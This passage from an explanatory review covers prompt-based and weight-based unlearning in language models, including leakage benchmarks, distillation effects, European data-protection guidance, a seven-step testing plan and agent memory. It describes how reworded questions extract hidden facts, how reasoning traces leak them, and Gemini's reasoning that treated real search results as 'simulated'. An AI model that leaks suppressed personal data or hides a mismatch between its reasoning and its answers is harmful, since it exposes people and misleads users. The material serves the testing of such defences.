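The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning produces this habit by rewarding right answers and treating "I don't know" as a failure. In their own training experiments, Llama-3.1-8B was first trained only on passages that contained the answer, and it still answered 99.6 percent of the multi-step questions whose passages did not. After training on an even mixture of both kinds of passage, it answered 17.8 percent of them. This could also explain why reasoning helped on the Tokyo question, where the model had a different answer to work towards, whereas PFaithBench requires it to decline to answer.

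#### Answering anyway is not the same as leaking

A model that answers anyway may be making something up, so the researchers count *leakage* only when the model gives the expected answer even though the passage no longer contains it. The table gives averages across the models in each family.

| Models | Answered anyway | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking off | 33.7% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3, thinking on | 59.7% | 14.7% |
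| Qwen3.5, thinking off | 35.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3.5, thinking on | 46.6% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.6, both modes averaged | 42.2% | 12.7% |

With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models answered anyway 26 percentage points more often, but leakage rose by only about 4 points. Qwen3.5 models also answered anyway more often, while their leakage fell. Most of the extra answers were therefore wrong. Wrong answers are a serious fault in a search assistant, but they may not expose a hidden fact.

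These figures leave out some answers from memory. One passage falsely gave the singer Camila Cabello's native language as Catalan. When the researchers removed that sentence, Llama-3.3-70B answered "Spanish". This counted as a wrong answer rather than leakage because the expected answer was "Catalan". A quarter of each average comes from counterfactual passages like this one, on which the researchers' retrained models almost never leaked by this definition. If the same holds for the Qwen3 models, their leakage with thinking on would be nearer 20 percent on the other three sets of questions.

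The Cabello example also shows how a passage can still support a fact that someone has deleted from it. The passage still gave her birthplace as Havana, and the model reasoned from Havana to Cuba to Spanish. It may never have recalled anything about her native language.

### Better answers, less use of the document

Training that makes a model more accurate can make it rely less on the document it is given. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied *on-policy distillation*, a common way to improve a small "student" model. The student writes its own answers, a larger "teacher" model gives its probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

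The student was Qwen3-4B, and the questions were about scientific papers. For each test question, the researchers also edited the one fact in the paper that determined the answer, such as a name or a number, and updated every other mention of it. In another version, they deleted the evidence.

| | Before distillation | After distillation | Distillation with paired documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original paper | 49.0% | 52.4% | 51.9% |
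| Correct on the edited paper | 44.5% | 39.2% | 42.7% |
| Kept the original answer after the edit | 20.1% | 35.8% | 25.9% |
| Abstained when the evidence was missing | 22.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |

The third row covers only the questions the model had answered correctly from the original paper. Across all questions, the model still gave the original answer despite the edit about 10 percent of the time before distillation and 19 percent after. A company that checked only accuracy on real papers would have seen an improvement.

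Ordinary training documents support only one answer to each question, so a student model that reads the document can give the same reply as one that relies on the answer it already prefers. When the replies match, training does not favour the model that reads. Consistent with this explanation, distillation raised the rate of keeping the original answer by about 5 percentage points where the student's earlier preference for it was weakest, and by about 20 where it was strongest.

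Training the student on the teacher's written reasoning made it keep the original answer more often. The rate rose from 20.1 to 29.6 percent, compared with 23.7 percent after training on answers alone. The student can evidently learn to write reasoning like the teacher's without learning to check it against the paper.

The remedy in the last column trains the student on two documents that support different answers to the same question. Let s(a | d) be the average log-probability per token of answer a given document d. In the French example, training would push the model to satisfy both

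s(Lyon | Lyon passage) ≥ s(Paris | Lyon passage) + m

and

s(Paris | true passage) ≥ s(Lyon | true passage) + m,

where m is a fixed margin, 0.2 in the experiments. A model that always prefers "Paris" can't satisfy both conditions. This recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy that distillation had cost on edited papers, but the student still kept the original answer more often than before distillation. An operator who relies on a prompt to hide facts should therefore repeat the tests whenever a newly distilled version of the model arrives, even if it scores better on everything else.

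### Wrong answers that are not memories

A model can depend on familiar material when it reasons without repeating the facts it remembers. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet and colleagues found that models reasoned less accurately about documents with invented names, dates and numbers, but rarely gave the remembered answer. Accuracy mostly fell furthest on questions that required inference other than arithmetic or working with dates. Of 325 wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave to reasoning questions about these documents, only six or seven matched the real-world fact.

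PFaithBench reports very different results. In the Qwen families, 15 to 31 percent of the answers that the passage did not support matched the expected answer. The most likely reason is that PFaithBench leaves real names in the passage and the question, and real names are stronger cues for recall than invented ones. An operator who wants to hide the capital of France has to mention France in the passage, so PFaithBench is probably the better guide for operators.

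Results from partly altered documents support this reading. When Tighidet's team varied the share of names and numbers they replaced, accuracy fell as that share rose towards half, then partly recovered as the document became entirely fictitious. A half-altered document puts false details next to real names, which creates a conflict that a fully invented document avoids.

Reasoning improved accuracy in these tests, but the models still did better on familiar material. The reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the ordinary version by 15.0 points on real documents and 12.6 on fictitious ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gained about 2 points on fictitious documents when its reasoning effort was raised from low to medium, but lost most of that gain at high effort.

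Questions that take several steps are also harder when every step is counterfactual. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) replaced whole chains of facts with invented ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of exactly correct answers fell from 59.1 to 50.9 percent. Adding false trails to the passages lowered it to 47.7 percent. The models also did worse as the chains got longer. These scores don't show how many of the errors were remembered facts, and the *MemoReason* results suggest that we shouldn't assume most were.

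### Complying without accepting the passage

A model can give the passage's answer while treating the passage as false in its reasoning. When the passage about Camila Cabello still included the sentence about Catalan, Llama-3.3-70B wrote that the claim seemed inconsistent with her birthplace, then answered "Catalan" as instructed.

In early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro relied on search results for recent news because its training data ended well before then. When a user asked who led the US Department of War, it correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its reasoning before that answer, it described the results, which had 2026 dates and referred to a second Trump term, as suggesting "alternate reality or satire". In its reasoning on another question, it described the results as "almost certainly simulated" and planned to answer as if they were about the present.

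The user found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end. A handful of examples can't show how common such reasoning was, but they do show that the follow rate, by which Gemini was faithful to its context, measures only the model's answers.

The reasoning could still affect answers to questions that the search results didn't fully answer. Gemini, when asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, reasoned that the user might want a forecast written as if it were news. A model that reasons this way could fill gaps in the results with predictions and present them as things that had happened.

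Gemini was going along with news that contradicted its memory. A model with a simulated cutoff similarly pretends not to know things it remembers. In both cases the model is role-playing and has to infer which facts the role covers. In the Tokyo question, it may apply the cutoff to the pandemic, if asked about it, but fail to apply it to the Olympics. An operator's Lyon passage could fail in the same way if the model treats it as a fiction about one fact and answers other questions about France from memory.

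### What the reasoning text gives away

Asai's team asked a model whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender, with a cutoff of 2021. With the plain prompt, the model leaked the fact by answering "Yes". With the step-by-step instruction, it answered "No", which counted as a success in the test. But the reasoning above that answer included the fact that the country's legislature had voted on 9 June 2021 to make Bitcoin legal tender, followed by a statement that the model had no information about anything after December 2020.

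Someone who saw only the final answer would learn nothing about the vote, but the reasoning would show them what happened, when it happened and that the model was supposed not to know. If the hidden fact were a person's address, the reasoning could reveal both the address and the request to hide it. An operator therefore has to keep the reasoning from users or search it for the hidden fact as carefully as the answer. The sentences that recall-based prompts ask for need the same precautions, since the model could put a hidden fact there too.

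Reasoning that never mentions the fact is weaker evidence that the fact had no effect. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, the models kept their advantage even when their reasoning appeared to respect the cutoff. A forecasting researcher can reject a forecast if its reasoning mentions the outcome. To trust a forecast whose reasoning doesn't mention it, they would need to compare the model with one whose training data ended before the event.

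## Judging whether prompt-based unlearning is good enough

A company that uses the Lyon passage to hide the capital of France can show that its chatbot answers "Lyon". Whether that is enough depends on what the company promised. If it promised that users would not see "Paris" in the chatbot's replies, it has to show that the passage works on every kind of question. The company cannot use a prompt to fulfill a promise that the model no longer contains the fact, because a prompt does not change the model's weights.

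### Hiding a fact and removing it

Users who can reach a model only through its provider's interface see only its outputs. Thaker and colleagues argue that a prompt or filter could then protect the data as well as fine-tuning (further training of the existing model). They add that nobody has conclusively shown that fine-tuned forgetting is harder to reverse than a prompt or filter is to bypass. If the provider has already published the weights, unlearning may be pointless because nobody can recall the copies.

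Thaker and colleagues assume that users are curious but honest, and will ask ordinary questions about the hidden subject without searching for wordings that defeat the prompt or adapting their questions to earlier replies. Some users of a public chatbot will do both. Thaker and colleagues also accept that the law may one day require companies to change the weights.

The opposing view is that data has not been removed if it still influences the weights, whatever the chatbot prints. Bogen and colleagues write that if a law requires a training example to be removed, a method that can't guarantee removal would probably not comply. Someone whose medical records were used in training without their consent may object even if no user ever sees the records. The weights may also be used later without the prompt, since the company might publish them, license them to another firm, have them stolen, or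 drop the passage from the next version of its product.

But Bogen and colleagues don't think removal is enough either. A model retrained without one patient's records may still infer that patient's illness from details in a user's question and what it learned from similar patients. Suppressing the output would help in that case. They think many people who ask for unlearning really want suppression, although they call instructions in a system prompt "generally imprecise". They want judges and regulators to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, rather than expect perfect results.

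They also classify most fine-tuning for unlearning as suppression, alongside prompts and filters, because it makes an output less likely without guaranteeing that the data no longer influences the model. They count only retraining without the data, or a method with the same guarantee, as removal. Few operators can afford that, so most are choosing between ways of hiding a fact, and Thaker's comparison of outputs is the right way to make that choice.

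### What data-protection authorities accept

European regulators accept hiding personal data as a partial remedy but do not treat it as erasure. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024), from the joint conference of Germany's data-protection authorities (DSK), filtering a model's outputs is not generally erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR, because the data behind an output may still be available to the model. Filters can still help protect the people concerned.

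In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), France's data protection authority, CNIL, ranks retraining as the most effective remedy. If retraining would be disproportionate, a company may filter the outputs instead, provided it can show that the filter is effective and that users can't get around it. Proportionality depends on the sensitivity of the data and the cost of acting. For example, a developer may in principle refuse to erase a public figure's data from a large language model that correctly reports that person's public functions, but if an insurance model reveals how a customer's claim was settled, the company must in principle find a solution.

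CNIL also prefers general rules against generating personal data over a list of people who have objected. Outsiders may be able to work out who is on such a list from how it changes the outputs, and refusals carry the same risk.

BVDW (2025), a German trade association for the digital industry, goes further. It argues that nobody can delete a person's data from inside a language model, so people's rights should apply to the model's outputs, as they do with search engines. The association has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison has some legal support. In 2019 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled on requests to remove results from Google searches for a person's name. Bogen and colleagues read the ruling as requiring Google to suppress those results without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

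The French and German guidance discusses filters, not prompts. A prompt alone would be unlikely to meet the French condition, because the model still produces the answer itself and "Paris" always has some probability.

### Why 98 percent can be too low

Suppose the Lyon passage holds on 98 percent of questions, and the model states the original fact on the other 2 percent. If the failures are independent, the probability that the fact appears at least once in 50 questions is

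1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Over 200 questions it is about 98 percent. One appearance is enough, since a user who has read "Paris" once knows it.

In practice failures are rarely independent, so the 64 percent figure can be far too high or too low. Each case in this table has an average failure rate of 2 percent.

| How the failures occur | Chance of seeing the fact in 50 questions |
|---|---|
| Independently | 64% |
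| In one conversation in ten, on 20 percent of its questions | 10% |
| On one wording in 50, every time; the user picks one wording at random and repeats it | 2% |
| On one wording in 50, every time; the user tries all 50 | 100% |

When failures cluster, most users never see the fact, and the few who do see it repeatedly. Clustering helps if users ask whatever comes to mind, but not against someone looking for the fact, who will keep changing the wording until the model states it. The earlier results with "Of course" suggest that the last row is a realistic case. A leak also makes further leaks likely in the same conversation, since the model can copy "Paris" from its own earlier reply.

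To keep the chance of a leak below 1 percent over 50 independent questions, the failure rate can be at most about one in 5,000. A tester would need roughly 15,000 questions without a failure to show this with 95 percent confidence, compared with about 150 to show that the rate is below 2 percent. All of TOFU contains 4,000 questions. Testers who can see the model's probabilities can skip much of this testing by reading the probability of "Paris" directly, at least when the answer is a single word.

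### Seven tests, in order

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), sets out sensible rules for testing unlearning. The tester should set the pass marks before seeing results. Every route to the fact has to stay below its own limit, so a good average can't make up for one bad route. The results also have to hold at later checks. If the tester skips a test, the claim of unlearning is unsupported.

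The plan below begins with the cheapest tests, so that an operator can repair the prompt before paying for the rest.

1. **Direct questions.** Ask "What is the capital of France?" many times, with the same random sampling that users will get. A pass shows that the prompt hides the fact when the question takes the form the operator had in mind.
2. **Paraphrases.** Add unfinished sentences, yes-or-no questions and questions with spelling mistakes. A pass shows that the first result did not depend on one wording.
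3. **Other languages.** A pass shows that the prompt also hides the fact outside the language it is written in, but only for the languages tested. The English-trained classifier in Pan and Wang's comparison missed most Russian questions.
4. **Consequences.** Ask which city the French president works in, or how far the capital is from Marseille. A pass shows that the model withholds what follows from the fact as well as the fact itself. This is probably the hardest test, given that cutoff prompts succeeded on only 19.2 percent of causal questions in one study.
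5. **Long conversations.** Ask the same questions after many turns about other things, and with long documents in the prompt. A pass shows that the operator's text still works when it is a small part of the context. It also shows that the software has not cut that text to make room for newer messages.
6. **The retain set.** Ask for the capital of Germany, the location of the Louvre and a range of unrelated questions. A pass shows that the model is not hiding Paris by refusing, or failing, to answer much else.
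7. **The prompt removed.** Repeat the earlier questions without the operator's text. Here the original answer should come back.

The last test is the closed-book check, a control that runs the model without the prompt. If the model answers "Paris" again, the prompt was hiding the fact, which means the prompt caused the earlier passes. That answer also confirms that the fact is still in the weights, so the operator can't claim to have removed it. The same run provides baseline scores for the retain set.

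At every step, the tester has to search the model's written reasoning as well as its answers, and include pictures in the tests if users can upload them. A model that passes all seven tests does not reveal the fact in normal use. The tests do not show whether it resists deliberate attack, which has to be tested by skilled people who try to break the system. Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to judge suppression similarly, by how hard it is to extract the hidden information.

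### What it costs to change the weights instead

When prompt-based unlearning fails, the model may state a fact it should withhold. Weight-based unlearning can cause the opposite failure, leaving the model unable to use a fact the user has just supplied. For example, someone who has had their personal records deleted from a model might later paste those records into a prompt to get help with a form, and the model should still be able to read them.

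Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested this on the invented authors from TOFU. They used six weight-based methods to make Gemma-2B and Qwen3-8B forget 5 percent of the data. They then asked the models about the forgotten authors with and without a passage that stated the answer. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

All six methods made Gemma worse at using the passage, lowering its score by between 15.5 and 100 percent. Five of the six lowered Qwen's score by at least 13.4 percent. One altered Gemma model read that an author had grown up in Karachi and answered "Tokyo". Another answered a different question by repeating the syllable "den". Peng and colleagues suggest that the effect of penalizing the model for producing the forgotten answers spreads through its internal vectors, so it also handles the same words badly when it reads them.

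Their remedy adds a third term to the quantity that training reduces:

J(w) = −λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + λ_c C.

Here w is the model's weights, L_f is its error on the forget set, which training increases because of the minus sign, and L_r is its error on the retain set. C measures how far the model's next-token probabilities differ from those of the original model when the passage is in the prompt. The λs set the importance of each term. In the French case, training would make the model less likely to answer "Paris" when given the question alone, but would preserve the original model's answer when a passage says that Paris is the capital.

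The table shows three methods' scores before and after the remedy. RMU disrupts the vectors the model computes for forgotten material, NPO adapts preference training to make the original answers less likely, and UNDIAL trains the model towards adjusted probabilities.

| Method and model | No passage (lower is better) | With the passage (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, Gemma | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
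| RMU, Qwen | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 |
| NPO, Gemma | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 |
| NPO, Qwen | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 |
| UNDIAL, Gemma | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| UNDIAL, Qwen | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 |

RMU removed the targeted knowledge most thoroughly, but it also removed nearly all of the model's ability to use the passage. The remedy restored that ability with almost no side effects. With NPO, the remedy brought back a little of the forgotten knowledge. The near-perfect scores are partly due to an easy test, because the models were trained on the same questions and passages used to test them. Scores were lower with longer passages and contradictory statements, but the remedy still helped a great deal.

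The remedy suits records and copyrighted books, which people may still want to give the model themselves. It would be a poor choice for weapons knowledge, because the developer may not want the model to help even a user who already has the instructions.

#### Training a false answer into the weights

An operator could also train the model to believe that Lyon is the capital, instead of saying so in every prompt. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, compared this approach with others on a benchmark about 200 real public figures. They divided the accuracy a model lost on the retain set by the accuracy it lost on the forget set:

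C_r = Δ_r / Δ_f.

A retain cost of 0.3 means that the model lost 3 points of wanted knowledge for every 10 points of unwanted knowledge it lost. HaluEval, a test on unrelated subjects, measured how well the model avoided false statements. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, which scored 0.708 on HaluEval before unlearning.

| What the training does | Retain cost | HaluEval score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
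| Makes the original text less likely (two methods) | 0.28 to 0.33 | 0.657 to 0.662 |
| Teaches refusals (two methods) | 0.44 to 0.54 | 0.851 to 0.918 |
| Teaches false answers (three methods) | 0.61 to 1.30 | 0.382 to 0.454 |

One method of teaching false answers therefore destroyed more wanted knowledge than unwanted knowledge. The HaluEval scores suggest that a model trained on falsehoods about some people becomes more likely to make things up elsewhere. Models trained to refuse scored high, but Ye and colleagues think the test rewarded them for refusing too often, so their scores don't show greater honesty. The pattern was less clear on Mistral-7B, where one refusal method lowered the HaluEval score about as much as one false-answer method did, though it also made the model forget more.

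Part of the damage comes from inconsistent false data. Many methods invent each false statement separately, so one training passage might say Stephen King was born in Beijing and another London. Ye and colleagues found that nearly half of the pairs of such passages pushed the weights in opposing directions, versus fewer than 10 percent of pairs of true passages. They then wrote one consistent false biography for each person and had a language model produce 500 passages from it, each of which was checked. Accuracy fell from 48.8 to 37.6 percent on the forget set and hardly changed on the retain set. A mixture with 90 percent consistent passages produced no such gain in forgetting.

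That consistent data reduces the drop in retain scores, relative to the original model, from about 0.80 to 0.65, which is still roughly twice the drop from the methods in the first row. Writing and checking the passages also takes extra computing. A false passage in the prompt avoids both problems because it doesn't change the weights. An operator who supplies several false passages should probably still make them agree with one another.

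### Agents that can look the fact up again

An *agent* is a language model that can carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine and often keeping notes from earlier conversations. Whatever it finds goes into its context. If the notes contain "Paris", the agent can copy the answer from them even if its weights no longer store the fact.

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around three routes by which a fact can return: the weights, stored memory and tool calls. The researchers turned TOFU's 200 invented authors into memory records and 800 web pages on a closed copy of the web. After weight-based unlearning, they asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B about the forgotten authors under four conditions: with memory only, search only, both, or neither. Comparing the conditions shows which route brought a fact back, which is hard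 to establish on the live web.

Their definition of success depends on the worst route:

Rec = max over c and α of E[S],

where c is the condition, α is the way someone questions the agent or lets it use its tools, and E[S] is the average degree to which the agent recovers the facts. Suppose an agent recovers 2 percent of the hidden facts from its weights, 5 percent from memory and 60 percent through search. Its score is 60 percent, because a user needs only one route.

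Lin and colleagues measure recovery crudely, scoring answers by the words they share with the correct one. A false answer can therefore score high if its wording is close to the correct answer's. By their formula, "The capital of France is Lyon" scores 83 percent against "The capital of France is Paris", because five of the six words match.

The other benchmark, BEMULA, tests whether agents forget information when asked. It comes from *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and contains 50 long conversation histories in which a simulated user reveals personal details and later asks the agent to forget some of them. The 135 requests cover single facts, combinations of facts, whole categories such as medical history, time periods, replacements, and conclusions that the agent could draw but the user never stated. Each history also has a control version with small talk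 in place of the requests. An agent gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it remembers that fact in the control version, so an agent that never stored the fact can't pass.

The evaluation covered six memory systems with three language models, and two of those models with the full conversation in the prompt. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5 percent), and most passed none. Some left the information open to simple attempts at extraction, while others deleted far more than the user had asked. The standard is strict because a system must store the fact, forget it, keep unrelated memories, learn similar facts later and resist extraction. Failing 98.5 percent of requests therefore doesn't mean that agents revealed the fact in reply to 98.5 percent of direct questions.

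The runs with the full conversation in the prompt amount to unlearning by prompt, since the context contains both the fact and the request to forget it. Memory systems may also keep the original message, an extracted fact and a summary, so deleting one copy leaves the others.

An operator can find and delete stored records, unlike information in the weights. CNIL considers it technically possible to act on a person's request directly in a knowledge base connected to a model. The operator should therefore delete the record and everything derived from it, and use the prompt only for what remains in the weights. Live web search is harder to control because the operator can't delete other people's pages.

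### Where a prompt is enough

Prompt-based unlearning suits cases where users cooperate and a leak does little harm. A teacher can use it to set an exercise about an invented France, and a novelist can use it to have a model play a character who has never heard of Paris. A company can use it to keep a hosted chatbot from discussing a subject such as the plot of an unreleased film, particularly if separate software checks the replies.

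Prompt-based unlearning also works as a stopgap. CNIL gives companies a month to answer a deletion request, with up to two more months for complicated cases, and lets them consider using filters until the next retraining. A prompt could add to the protection those filters provide. An operator can also try out a planned deletion with a prompt to see which related answers it affects before paying to change the weights.

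A prompt is the wrong tool for a company that must certify that it has erased someone's data. It can't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the prompt. A prompt alone is also too weak for weapons knowledge, because some users will keep trying and one success may be enough to cause harm. It is also too weak alone for an agent that can search the open web for the fact.

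Forecasting tests are a harder case, even though nobody is attacking the model, because none of the seven tests would reliably detect that knowledge of a later event had influenced a forecast. A researcher can avoid the problem by asking about events that have not happened yet.
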